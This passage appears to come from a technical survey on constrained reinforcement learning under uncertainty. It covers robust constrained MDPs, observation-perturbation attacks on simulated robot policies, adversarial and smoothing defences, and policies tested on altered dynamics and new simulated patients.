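A finite constrained MDP is a linear program, so older work on linear programs with inexact data is a useful comparison. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, examined 90 problems from NETLIB, a standard test collection. They changed only coefficients that looked like measurements and so were unlikely to be exact. An error of 0.01% in these coefficients could break some constraint by more than 50% in 13 of the problems, and by more than 100% in 6.

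The problem PILOT4 was particularly fragile. In the worst case, errors of up to 0.1% could break one constraint by 450% of its required value. Violations were also common under random errors. Lecture slides from Stanford CME 307 report a simulation with 1,000 samples in which the constraint failed half the time, with an average violation of 125%.

These percentages don't carry over directly to a constrained MDP. In a general linear program, large positive and negative terms can nearly cancel, so a tiny error in each can be much larger than their sum. A policy's expected cost is a sum of non-negative terms, which can't cancel, so a 0.1% error in the direct route's risk changes the delivery robot's cost by only 0.1%. In longer problems, the balance equations carry errors forward from step to step, which produces the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

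When Ben-Tal and Nemirovski required the constraints to hold for all errors of a given size, the solutions were still almost optimal. Perhaps those problems had many nearly optimal solutions, only some of them fragile. The delivery robot has no such choice of solutions, so it loses 100 units of reward for each unit of safety margin.

When an engineer adds a safety margin, the cost limit changes but the dynamics stay the same. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the new optimal policy may be far from the old one, however small the change in the limit. They also find a case in which this doesn't happen. Changing an optimal policy's probabilities only in states where it already randomises, without introducing any new action, gives a policy that is optimal for whatever cost it now has.

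With one constraint, where a single randomised choice is enough, the engineer can adjust the policy by changing the probability of that choice. The delivery robot's probability of taking the direct route instead of the detour can range from 0 to 1, and every cost limit between 0 and 0.04 has an optimal probability. In a larger problem, adjusting one probability covers only part of the range of limits, and a margin that goes beyond that part requires a different policy. The result also doesn't cover changes in the dynamics, where the same probability can lead to a different cost.

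### Requiring the limit to hold in every environment

A safety margin treats every unit of cost in the simulator alike, even if some are much less certain than others. Suppose two direct routes both earn 10 and have a risk of 0.04 in the simulator. The risk on one is known exactly, while ice could raise the other's to 0.08. An engineer who uses only a margin has no reason to prefer either route. If the robot uses the icy one, it needs a margin of 0.005 to be safe, which lowers its reward to 6.5. An engineer who knows about the ice can choose the other route and keep the full reward of 7.

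Robust constrained MDPs make use of such knowledge. They name an uncertainty set $\mathcal U$ and solve

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal U}J_r(\pi;P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal U}J_c(\pi;P)\le d.$$

Most methods assume that the set is rectangular, meaning that the worst transition for one state and action can be chosen independently of the others. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025), for instance, uses a separate ball of possible transition probabilities around an estimate for each state-action pair. Dynamic programming can then find the worst case for a given policy by working backwards, state by state.

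Rectangularity can make the worst case too pessimistic. Suppose the direct route crosses ten junctions, each with a risk of 0.004 that ice could raise to 0.006, and the engineer knows that at most one junction freezes at a time. The total risk then cannot exceed 0.042, and the robot can take the route on 24% of its trips and earn 6.95. A rectangular set cannot include that limit, so it allows all ten junctions to freeze at once. The total risk can then reach 0.06, and the robot should take the route on only a sixth of its trips.

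The robust problem is also harder than it looks, because reward and cost can have different worst cases. In the roadworks example, suppose the direct route is closed on anywhere from none to half of all days. If the robot chooses that route on a quarter of its trips, its reward is lowest, at 6.5, when closures are most frequent, but its cost is highest, at 0.01, when there are none. In the robust problem, the policy is judged by both figures, even though no single environment produces both.

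### Why the Lagrange multiplier no longer suffices

The Lagrangian method treats $r-\lambda c$ as a single reward in a single environment. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) explain in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* that this fails when the worst environment for reward differs from the worst environment for cost, because no single environment gives both worst-case values. The usual proof that there is no duality gap also fails, because it needs a convex set of occupancy measures, and *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) notes that the occupancy measures in the worst environments may not form a convex set.

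*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a nonzero duality gap, which can be retold as a robot that needs maintenance. The robot earns 1 on each step that it works. On any working step it can also ask for maintenance, and if the workshop has room, it spends the next step there and earns nothing. The chance of finding room is between 0.25 and 0.75, the discount factor is 0.5, and the expected discounted number of maintenance steps must reach a set minimum. The worst case for reward is a 0.75 chance of finding room, while the worst case for meeting the maintenance minimum is a 0.25 chance.

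Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22, but it comes from a minimum of 1, which no policy can reach. Even a robot that always asks can guarantee only 0.22. Their formulas still give a gap when the minimum is attainable. With a minimum of 0.1, the best memoryless policy asks on 42% of working steps and guarantees a reward of 1.727, while the Lagrangian calculation gives 1.755.

The robot can close this gap by choosing at random at the start of each episode, with probability 0.45 of asking on every working step and otherwise never asking. It then meets the minimum exactly in the worst case and guarantees 1.755. In a single known environment, a memoryless policy could reproduce that robot's occupancy measure. Here, such a policy would have to ask on 42% of working steps if room is scarce but only 37% if room is plentiful, and a policy fixed in advance cannot do both. Ma and colleagues mention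 earlier work that restored duality by drawing a deterministic policy at random at the start. They object that this changes the problem, since the classical version considers memoryless policies that randomise at each step.

A policy can also benefit from remembering what has happened during the episode. Ganguly and Ghosh describe a process that passes through one of two states, with nominally equal probability, before reaching a third. The first state gives a reward of 1 and the second gives a safety credit of 1. In the third, the policy chooses either a reward of 1 or a credit of 1, and its expected total credit must be at least 1. A policy with memory picks whichever it has not yet received, so it always ends with one of each. (The printed proof reverses these two choices by mistake.) If the probability of the first state can vary from 40% to 60%, a memoryless policy must choose the credit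 at least 60% of the time, which limits its guaranteed expected reward to 0.8. This loss shrinks to zero as the uncertainty does, consistent with the older result that memoryless policies are enough in a known environment.

Their remedy is to include in the state how much of the requirement is still unmet. The resulting algorithm needs roughly $SAH^5/\varepsilon^2$ queries to a simulator to bring both the loss of reward and the violation below $\varepsilon$. For ten states ($S$), two actions ($A$), ten steps ($H$) and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 200 million queries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The simulator must also be able to start from any state.

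### Algorithms that do without duality

Gradient methods can get stuck at a bad policy even when the correct multiplier is known. Kitamura and colleagues construct a problem with two environments, one worst for the objective and the other worst for the constraint. At one bad policy, the objective and constraint gradients cancel. The penalised objective there is worse than its optimum by at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$. For $\gamma=0.99$ this gap is 18.6, while the objective and constraint totals can each be at most 100.

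Their alternative, the epigraph form, never adds the two gradients. It sets a target reward $y$ and asks whether any policy can reach it within the cost limit, that is, whether

$$\min_\pi\max\Big\{y-\min_{P\in\mathcal U}J_r(\pi;P),\ \max_{P\in\mathcal U}J_c(\pi;P)-d\Big\}\le 0.$$

The algorithm raises the target when a test succeeds and lowers it when a test fails, halving the search range each time. For the delivery robot with a direct-route risk between 0.04 and 0.06, a target of 7 fails because reaching it requires taking the direct route on a quarter of trips, which has a worst-case cost of 0.015. A target of 6.5 succeeds, 6.75 fails, and the search converges on 6.67. To test each target, the algorithm improves whichever of the two terms is larger at that point.

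The 2024 paper presented this as the first method guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy. That guarantee was wrong, and the paper now opens with an erratum. The epigraph form is sound, but the proof assumed that the test for each target could not get stuck at a bad policy. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can, using a problem with three states, two actions and two environments. Always choosing one action has a worst-case cost of 0.505, and always choosing the other has a worst-case cost of 0.1. But every small step away from the worse policy raises the worst-case cost, so gradient descent with small steps stays near that policy.

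A better algorithm cannot fully fix this, because the same paper proves that finding a nearly optimal memoryless policy for a robust constrained MDP is NP-hard, even for a rectangular set. Deciding whether a feasible policy exists is also NP-hard, but that result depends on having several constraints. With one constraint and a rectangular set, an engineer can use dynamic programming to find the policy with the lowest worst-case cost, then check whether that cost is within the limit.

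The experiments in the 2024 paper don't depend on the faulty proof. Kitamura and colleagues generated small random problems with five constraints and averaged the results over ten runs. The epigraph method found feasible policies with good objective values in all three settings: five candidate environments, a rectangular set, and a single known environment. The Lagrangian method found no feasible policy in the rectangular setting, and averaging its policies failed with the five environments. So the epigraph method may well be useful, but an engineer has to check the policy it returns.

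The rectified method of Ma and colleagues, from August 2025, avoids both the multiplier and the search over targets. At each iteration it estimates the worst-case reward and cost of the current policy. If the cost exceeds the limit by more than a tolerance, it updates the policy to reduce the cost. If the cost is acceptable but the reward is below the best recorded so far, it updates the policy to raise the reward. When both are acceptable, it records the policy and makes its reward the new target. At the end it returns the best recorded policy. CRPO, the method it builds on, instead picks its final policy at random and can swing back and forth around the limit.

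This guarantee also needed a correction, because its first version claimed convergence to the optimum. After reviewers and other researchers discussed it online, Ma and colleagues added an error term proportional to the diameter of the uncertainty set, which is the largest total variation between any two of its environments. After $T$ iterations, both the loss of reward and the permitted violation are of order $1/\sqrt T$ plus this term, which more training does not reduce. They concede that a method that ignored the uncertainty should satisfy a bound of the same form. The theorem therefore adds little to the general bound above as a guarantee of safety under change.

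The experiments are more favourable to the method. In a small grid world where the robot could slip in testing but not in training, the rectified method learned the longer, safer path, while CRPO learned the shortest one. In Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill, the rectified method incurred much less cost for speeding when the gravity setting rose from 0.0025 to 0.003.

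Another way round the mismatch between the two worst cases is to change the penalty. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, let an adversary choose the disturbances, and maximise the worst case of a score which, written in terms of cost, is

$$J_r-\lambda\,\max\{0,\ J_c-d\}.$$

The penalty gives no credit for slack (cost below the limit). If a policy stays within the limit whatever the adversary does, the penalty is always zero, and the adversary can reduce the objective only by lowering the reward. A Lagrangian would reward slack, so the adversary would have to weigh lower reward against higher cost even below the limit. The fixed weight $\lambda$ must be large enough that a policy never gains by breaking the limit. For the delivery robot in its original environment, any value above the multiplier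 of 100 is enough.

Ganguly and colleagues prove that the total loss of reward and the total violation both grow more slowly than the number of episodes. Their total violation doesn't let slack in one episode cancel a violation in another. But their bounds contain a constant greater than 1 raised to the power of the episode length. If that constant were 1.1, an episode of 100 steps would multiply the bound by nearly 14,000.

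### The edge of the uncertainty set

When the direct route's risk can lie anywhere from 0.04 to 0.06, the robust optimum takes that route one time in six. The guaranteed reward falls from 7 to 6.67. If the real risk is still 0.04, as in the simulator, the cost is 0.0067, which is below the limit. The cost reaches the limit when the risk is 0.06, the worst case in the set. If the risk is 0.07, the cost is 0.0117 and the robot violates the constraint again, though the original optimum would do worse, with a cost of 0.0175.

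The robust optimum reaches the cost limit for the same reason as the ordinary one, at least if the robot may toss a coin at the start of each episode. If its cost in the worst environment were below the limit, the robot could use that slack to get a higher guaranteed reward. So in a tempting robust problem, maximizing reward removes any protection that the set doesn't explicitly require.

A wider set moves this edge outwards, at a price:

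| Highest risk in the set | Share of trips on the direct route | Guaranteed reward | Cost if the real risk is 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 25% | 7.00 | 0.0100 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 6.80 | 0.0080 |
| 0.06 | 16.7% | 6.67 | 0.0067 |
| 0.10 | 10% | 6.40 | 0.0040 |
| 0.20 | 5% | 6.20 | 0.0020 |

The loss in performance stays modest because the detour is always safe. If the detour's own risk could be as high as 0.015, every policy would have a worst-case cost of at least 0.015 and none would meet the limit. The engineer would then have to loosen the limit, narrow the set or improve the robot. An algorithm cannot make that decision, and if it allows small violations, the engineer might not notice that a decision is needed.

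For an environment outside the set, the general bound still applies, measured from the nearest environment inside. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a maximum cost of 1 per step, if the real environment differs from that one by at most 0.001 in total variation, the cost exceeds the limit by at most 9.9. Some robust optimisation methods plan for this case by enforcing the constraint strictly in a normal range of conditions and allowing a violation outside it that grows in proportion to the distance. If a small change in the environment can sharply raise the cost, as it can near a cliff, there may be no useful constant of proportionality.

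Other people's reactions are especially difficult to fit into an uncertainty set. Ganguly and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car merging into a busy lane, where an aggressive merge may provoke another driver to block the car and a hesitant one may encourage others to close the gap. They argue that a fixed set cannot capture such behaviour. This seems too strong, because the worst case over a set covers an environment that responds to the policy, as long as every response lies within the set. The difficulty is choosing a set that includes those responses. If an engineer uses a small ball around a simulator in which other drivers ignore the car, a driver who blocks the car is probably outside it.

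## Simulation experiments with false observations

A policy that is robust to changes in the dynamics can still break its cost limit if its observations are wrong. Liu and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2022, in the study that also defined tempting problems. They kept the simulated environment the same as in training and slightly changed only the policy's observations. Policies that had incurred almost no cost then went far over the limit. Researchers have since proposed other remedies and tested other kinds of error, mostly on the same family of simulated tasks.

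### Why errors that raise reward also raise cost

In Liu and colleagues' model, an adversary replaces the true state $s$ with a false observation $\nu(s)$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of it. The policy chooses an action based on the false observation, but the action's effect and cost depend on the true state. The robot therefore behaves exactly as if it observed the true state and followed a different policy, $\pi\circ\nu$. The constrained MDP hasn't changed, so in a tempting problem $\pi\circ\nu$ must exceed the cost limit if it earns more reward than the best feasible policy.

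The delivery robot that chooses its route by its starting position goes direct when it starts in the leftmost quarter of a range a few millimetres wide, and otherwise takes the detour. On average, it earns a reward of 7 at a cost of 0.01, which is the limit. If its position sensor reads too far left by a quarter of the range, the robot goes direct on half of its trips and earns 8 at a cost of 0.02. If the sensor reads too far right by the same amount, the robot always takes the detour and earns 6 at no cost. An alarm for rewards below 6.5 would go off only in the second case, although the robot exceeds the cost limit in the first.

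Liu and colleagues argue that real monitoring often works this way. Speed and progress towards a goal are easy to track, while there may be no sign of a collision until it happens. People also tend to set a minimum for performance but no maximum, because it is hard to say when a vehicle has arrived suspiciously early.

An error that raises a policy's reward is guaranteed to cause a violation only if the policy was optimal before the error. If the delivery robot took the direct route on 10% of its trips, an error that raised this share to 20% would increase its reward from 6.4 to 6.8 and its cost from 0.004 to 0.008, which is still within the limit. An error can also cause a violation without raising the reward, by making a robot both clumsier and more dangerous.

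### A bound on the cost of an episode

How much an error can raise the cost depends on how strongly the policy reacts to it. Suppose that shifting the observation by a distance $x$ changes the policy's action probabilities by at most $Lx$ in total variation. A small $L$ means a smooth policy, which acts similarly in similar states. For any feasible policy, Liu and colleagues prove that

$$J_c(\pi\circ\nu)\le d+2L\epsilon\,C\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\gamma L\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)\Big(p_{\max}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big),$$

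where $C$ is the largest one-step cost and $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability, over all states and actions, of entering an unsafe state on the next step. If $L$ or $\epsilon$ is zero, the added term vanishes.

The delivery robot example shows why smoothness matters separately from slack. A robot that chooses its route by coin toss has the same reward and cost as one that chooses based on its starting position, and neither has any slack. But the coin-tossing robot ignores its position, so its $L$ is zero and a false position reading cannot affect it.

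For most trained policies the bound is too loose to be useful. With $\gamma=0.99$, $C=1$ and $L\epsilon=0.001$, it allows the cost to rise by 27.9 out of a maximum of 100. A shorter calculation, like the one for changed dynamics, gives a bound of $L\epsilon C/(1-\gamma)^2=10$. Real values of $L\epsilon$ can be much larger. If a policy samples actions from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1 and a false observation shifts the mean by 0.05, the total variation is 0.2 and the bound exceeds 100. If the policy is deterministic, any shift in its action gives a total variation of 1.

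Because $p_{\max}$ appears in the bound, Liu and colleagues also recommend keeping a safe distance from unsafe states. The advice may be sound, but the bound barely supports it, since with $\gamma=0.99$, lowering $p_{\max}$ from 1 to 0 reduces the last bracket only from 100 to 99.

### Attacks on trained policies

Liu and colleagues ran the experiments on a simulated car, drone and four-legged "ant". In the Run task, which rewards speed, the robot incurs a cost of 1 on each step above the speed limit and 1 on each step outside the boundaries. In the Circle task, it earns reward for moving around a circle that extends beyond a safe region, and incurs a cost of 1 on each step outside that region. They trained policies using PPO-Lagrangian with a damped multiplier and tested them with five random seeds and 50 episodes per policy. The error range $\epsilon$ was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for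 the other robots.

Two of their attacks were new. At each step, the first searches the allowed range for the false observation that leads to the highest expected future cost, and the second searches for the one that leads to the highest expected future reward. Both use neural networks to estimate these quantities for the policy under attack. The table shows average totals per episode.

| Task | Reward, no errors | Cost, no errors | Cost, random errors | Cost, cost-maximising errors | Reward, reward-maximising errors | Cost, reward-maximising errors |
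|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 0.2 | 16.7 | 184 | 625 | 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 0.0 | 20.5 | 79 | 359 | 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 66 | 714 | 121 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 1.3 | 29.6 | 39 | 296 | 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 4.6 | 14.3 | 24 | 122 | 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 67 | 232 | 81 |

On Car-Run, both attacks raised the car's cost from 0.16 to 184 and its reward from 561 to 625. An episode lasts 200 steps, so the car was probably speeding for nearly the whole episode. An operator watching for low reward would not have noticed the attacks. An alarm for high reward would have worked well, because the car's reward normally varied by only about 1 from episode to episode, but it would have worked less well on Ant-Run, where the reward rose by less than 2%.

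Random errors of the same size did less harm, but they still took four of the six policies over the cost limit of 5. Errors chosen to minimise reward barely raised the cost. On Car-Run they reduced the reward to 497 and the cost to zero, presumably because they made the car drive more slowly. An older attack from ordinary reinforcement learning, which pushes the policy as far as possible from its usual action, left the cost near zero on Car-Run but raised it to 48 on Drone-Run.

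The reward-maximising attack lowered the reward on two of the Circle tasks, in one case from 707 to 122. This should hardly be possible with exact estimates and an exact search, because the attack could always leave the observation unchanged. The most likely causes are errors in the estimates of future reward or a search that missed the best observation. The cost-maximising attack also fell short of its ideal version, which Liu and colleagues prove produces at least as much cost as any other attack. On Ant-Run, the reward-maximising attack produced nearly twice as much cost as the cost-maximising one. The costs in the table are therefore lower bounds on the cost that the worst observation errors could cause.

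### Adversarial training and its price

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues attack the policy while it learns. The robot gathers its training data with false observations, and the algorithm sets the Lagrange multiplier from the cost the robot incurs under attack. The error range starts small and grows, because strong attacks early in training would keep the robot from learning the task. The next table gives results for policies trained against cost-maximising errors. Its last column shows the higher of the costs under the two new attacks.

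| Task | Reward without errors, standard training | Reward without errors, adversarial training | Loss of reward | Cost under attack after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 506 | 10% | 0.02 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 263 | 24% | 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 615 | 12% | 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 270 | 40% | 9.0 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 310 | 56% | 11.2 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 122 | 35% | 9.0 |

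On Car-Run, the method nearly eliminated the cost while losing a tenth of the reward. On the other tasks, it removed most of the damage but left the cost above the limit of 5, and it lost much more reward on the Circle tasks. Training against reward-maximising errors gave somewhat safer policies. Under these two attacks, their highest cost was 6.8, and they exceeded the limit on three of the six tasks.

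In theory, a policy that stays within the limit under the ideal cost-maximising attack is safe against every error in the range. Staying within the limit under the practical attack doesn't guarantee this. On the Run task, the adversarially trained drone had a cost of 3.0, within the limit, under the kind of attack it had trained against, but 13.5 under the reward-maximising attack.

Training on random errors was much less reliable. On Car-Run it reduced the cost under random errors from 16.7 to 1.0, but the cost under both new attacks stayed at 184. On Drone-Run it cut the cost under the cost-maximising attack from 79 to almost zero, but the reward-maximising attack still produced a cost of 33. On every task, at least one of the two attacks produced a cost above 20.

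### Slack, closeness to danger and sensitivity

Liu and colleagues connect these failures to the theorem that the best policy has no slack, but most of their trained policies were well below the cost limit. The appendix lists a limit of 5 for every task, and the car on Car-Run used only 0.16 of it. The two policies close to the limit, on Drone-Circle and Ant-Circle, weren't affected more than the others, and Drone-Circle had the smallest increase in cost under the two new attacks.

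A safety margin wouldn't have helped much either, because the car's policy would have been feasible without any change even if the training limit had been 1 instead of 5. The experiments show that safe reinforcement learning can produce fragile policies, but they don't test the theorem.

Physical closeness to danger better explains the Run tasks. Each step above the speed limit has a cost of 1, however small the excess. A car that drives just below the limit has no cost, but if its observations slightly understate its speed, it may exceed the limit on almost every step. Reward in this task mostly measures distance covered, so the rise from 561 to 625 suggests that the attacked car was only about 11% faster. Its reward rose by about 0.35 for each additional unit of cost. At that rate, using up its slack before the attack would have added less than 2 to its reward, which may be why training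 left the slack unused.

Results for other algorithms on Car-Run loosely fit this explanation. The attack raised the cost to 168 for a SAC-Lagrangian policy that normally earned a reward of 545, but only to 27 for a FOCOPS policy that normally earned 509. But these policies came from different training methods, so they probably differed in more than speed.

Liu and colleagues also tested a method that smooths the policy by penalising it when a false observation changes its action probabilities. On Car-Run, the version that used cost-maximising errors earned a reward of 552 without the attack, so the car was nearly as fast as the original. The attack raised its reward by only 16, compared with 64 for the original, and its cost only to 3.3. The adversarially trained car's reward rose by 47, from 506 to 553, which is just below what the original car earned without errors. Smoothing seems to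 have made the car react less to false observations, while adversarial training seems to have mostly made it drive more slowly, so that the errors only brought it up to the speed limit.

Smoothing worked less well on other tasks. On Ant-Run, the same version lost almost half its reward and still had a cost of 34 under attack, and on Ant-Circle it learned nothing useful. Liu and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages the policy from learning highly rewarded actions, because the attacks tend to find observations for which the policy would take those actions, and the penalty forces it to act there as it does in less rewarding states.

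The gap between random and deliberate errors could arise even if neural networks are not especially fragile, because random errors partly cancel from step to step, while an adversary can push in the same direction every time. A hand-written controller that held the car at 98% of the speed limit would speed constantly if its speedometer read 5% low. Attacking a hand-written controller that matched the trained policy's speed and cost would help measure the network's contribution, but the study has no such comparison.

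### Robust training without attacking the robot

Adversarial training requires the robot to act on false observations while it collects data, which would be dangerous with a real vehicle. *Towards Robust and Safe Reinforcement Learning with Benign Off-policy Data* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proposes SAFER, which avoids this. The robot collects data with correct observations, and the algorithm falsifies only stored copies of them.

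Each round of training has two stages. The algorithm first samples several actions for each stored state and calculates how likely the policy should be to take each one. The target probabilities are

$$q(a\mid s)\propto \pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q_r(s,a)-\lambda Q_c(s,a)}{\eta}\Big),$$

where $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the estimated future reward and cost after action $a$, $\lambda$ is the price of cost, and $\eta$ keeps the target close to the current policy. The algorithm then trains the network to reproduce these probabilities, both from the true observation and from the worst false one it can find nearby. A separate constraint limits how far the network's response to the false observation may differ from the current policy's response to the true one.

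The comparison below uses CVPO, the method SAFER builds on, with the same cost limit of 5. It shows the higher of the costs under the two attacks.

| Task | CVPO: reward without errors | CVPO: cost under attack | SAFER: reward without errors | SAFER: cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 622 | 45 | 610 | 2.0 |
| Car-Circle | 297 | 57 | 259 | 0.3 |
| Drone-Run | 347 | 71 | 193 | 0.7 |
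| Ant-Run | 687 | 165 | 496 | 1.5 |

SAFER stayed within the limit on every task, though on Drone-Run it lost 44% of the reward. It had fewer violations during training than adversarial training did for the same reward. Its final policies weren't clearly better, since adversarially trained policies also stayed within the limit in the same tests and earned more on three of the four tasks when observations were correct. On Drone-Run, the highest cost of the adversarially trained policies was 1.5, compared with 13.5 in the 2022 study, and their reward with correct observations was almost the same as in that study. The earlier failures may therefore have come more from details of training or of the attack than from adversarial training itself.

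This study also provides more direct evidence about sensitivity, because it varies the constraint on the policy's response to false observations. On Ant-Run, loosening that constraint in steps from 0.05 to 0.12 steadily raised the cost under attack from 0.15 to 12, while the reward stayed between 531 and 586. On Ball-Circle, the cost rose from 1.7 to 5.4 and the reward from 537 to 696. Removing the constraint entirely on Car-Circle raised the normal reward from 259 to 374 and the attacked cost from 0.3 to 48. A less sensitive network thus seems safer, but it gives up an amount of reward that varies by task. The constraint also limits how fast the policy can change during training, so it may affect more than sensitivity.

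Liu and colleagues caution that they tested SAFER only on simple tasks. SAFER relies on accurate estimates of future cost, which are hard to learn when costs are rare and episodes are long.

### Errors that persist over time

Real sensor errors often last. Glare from a low sun can affect a camera for minutes, and a positioning system can drift steadily in one direction. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, studied attacks in which the error $p_t$ at each step must resemble the previous one:

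$$\|p_t-p_{t-1}\|\le\bar\epsilon_t,\qquad \bar\epsilon_t=\bar\epsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\,\|p_{t-1}\|.$$

The permitted change $\bar\epsilon_t$ never shrinks, so consecutive errors can differ more as the episode goes on. If the errors stay at the full size $\epsilon$, the permitted change grows by $\alpha\epsilon$ per step. Two errors within the range differ by at most $2\epsilon$, so the restriction then has no effect after at most $2/\alpha$ steps. With $\alpha=0.1$, that is 20 steps of a 200-step episode. The attack therefore represents a gradual onset better than a lasting drift.

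The experiments used a ball and a car on the Run and Circle tasks, with ten seeds and 50 episodes. The correlated attack was designed to both lower reward and raise cost. On Ball-Run, it raised the cost of a standard PPO-Lagrangian policy from 4.6 to 242, while the ordinary cost-maximising attack raised it only to 11. On Car-Run, the cost was 31 under the correlated attack and 282 under the ordinary one. An ideal attack whose errors must be similar cannot do more harm than an ideal attack that can use any errors in the same range, so the Ball-Run result suggests that the ordinary attack was far from the worst case there. On Car-Run, the goal of lowering reward probably weakened the correlated attack, because a slower car is less likely to exceed the speed limit.

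Adversarial training against the ordinary attack gave only partial protection against the correlated one. On Ball-Run, the resulting policy had a cost of 4.6 under the ordinary attack and 29 under the correlated one. On Ball-Circle, the costs were 8.6 and 25. The trained car did about as well against both attacks.

Xu and colleagues' method, TCRL, trains without an explicit attacker. For each state, it calculates bounds on the actions the network could choose for any observation within the error range. A critic then learns what the future cost would be if the policy took the worst of those actions at every step. (The printed training target takes the minimum of these costs, but the definition takes the maximum, so the minimum is presumably a mistake.) Two further constraints limit how strongly rewards correlate over time and how quickly their distribution changes.

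TCRL had the lowest costs of the methods tested under the correlated attack, between 0.2 and 3.8 on the four tasks. Under the ordinary cost-maximising attack, its costs were higher than the adversarially trained policy's on every task, and reached 15.6 on Ball-Circle. When Xu and colleagues removed the worst-case cost estimate, the cost under the correlated attack rose from 1.6 to 28 on Ball-Run and from 0.2 to 21 on Car-Run. Removing the two reward constraints mainly lowered the reward, so the cost estimate seems to provide most of the safety.

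TCRL's rewards are harder to explain. On Car-Run, an attack meant to lower the reward raised it from 760 to 900, with a cost of only 0.18. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a defensive strategy that works well under attack. But false observations only make the car follow a different policy in the same environment, so some policy must be able to earn 900 with almost no cost. Without false observations, the standard policy earned only 814 and TCRL's earned 760. If the figures are right, both were well short of the best feasible reward, so comparing them shows little about how much reward a policy must give up to be robust.

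Researchers also disagree about which kind of training protects best. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) showed that an attacker can find harmful observation errors from recordings of a robot's safe behaviour, without access to its policy. In those tests, smoothing the policy reduced the cost under attack, while adversarial training protected inconsistently. Liu and colleagues had found adversarial training more reliable than smoothing.

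## Simulation experiments with changed dynamics and new patients

A change in the dynamics is harder to handle than false observations, which change what a policy does but not what its actions lead to. When the dynamics change, the same action has a different effect, and staying within the cost limit may require behaviour that the policy never learned. AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid tasks published by DeepMind researchers in 2017, includes a simple test of this. In its lava world, an agent learns to reach a goal past a lake of lava, and the test then shifts the safe crossing by one row. Standard agents that had learned a safe route did badly after the shift, and some ran straight at the lava. The penalty for touching lava was part of the reward, so the test showed that safe behaviour can fail to carry over, but not what happens to a cost limit.

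### Robots with altered bodies

In early tests with a cost limit, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues trained policies on simulated robots and then changed one physical property at a time (*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, 2020). The table lists the six tasks they used to compare methods. The limits apply to the average cost per step.

| Robot | What the constraint covers | Cost limit | Property changed | Normal value | Test values |
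|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Speed of the pole | 0.115 | Damping of the cart | 0.001 | 1.0 to 2.6 |
| Cart and pole | Speed of the pole | 0.115 | Damping of the joint | 0 | 0.0025 to 0.035 |
| Cart and pole | Speed of the pole | 0.115 | Mass of the pole | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.8 |
| Four-legged robot | Joint angles | 0.7 | Length of the shins | 0.25 | 0.85 to 1.2 |
| Two-legged walker | Joint speeds | 0.1 | Length of the thighs | 0.225 | 0.148 to 0.21 |
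| Two-legged walker | Joint speeds | 0.1 | Length of the torso | 0.3 | 0.42 to 0.57 |

In a preliminary test on ten tasks, one policy per task was trained to meet its cost limit in the normal simulator and then run, unchanged, on altered versions of the simulator. Larger changes generally lowered the reward more and pushed the cost further above the limit.

Across the six tasks in the table, ordinary constrained policies exceeded the limit by an average of 0.18 or 0.19, depending on the underlying algorithm. In five of the six tasks the limit was 0.1 or 0.115, so an excess of that size would put the cost at more than two and a half times the limit. But the average includes both plausible simulator errors, such as a pole 50% heavier than normal, and changes large enough to make a different robot, such as shins nearly five times their normal length.

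One of these failures doesn't fit the idea that seeking reward pushes a policy to its constraint limit. In the experiment that altered the walker's thighs, the ordinary policies' Lagrange multiplier quickly fell to zero during training, a sign that the limit wasn't reducing their reward. These policies still exceeded the limit when the thighs were shorter. A change in the dynamics can evidently cause a violation even when the problem isn't tempting.

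The remedy was a practical version of the uncertainty sets used in robust constrained MDPs. During training, the robot moved only in the normal simulator, but at each step the algorithm also calculated where the same action would have led in two altered simulators. It then learned from the worst of the three outcomes. When Mankowitz and colleagues applied this to both reward and cost, the average excess fell to 0.10, and the average reward on the altered robots rose from 673 to 734 with one algorithm and from 599 to 752 with the other, out of a maximum of 1,000. When they applied it to reward alone, the reward still rose but the excess stayed at 0.17 and 0.19, so in these tests a policy that kept working after a change was not necessarily safer.

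An excess of 0.10 is still about as large as most of the limits. The excess may be partly because every altered torso and shin in the tests was longer than any in training, so those robots lay outside the uncertainty set. With altered thighs, the robust policies' costs were well below the limit, and Mankowitz and colleagues say these policies may be too conservative.

### One patient's policy on nine others

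A doctor doesn't know in advance how strongly a new patient will respond to insulin. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) used simulated diabetes care to test whether a policy trained on one patient stays safe on others.

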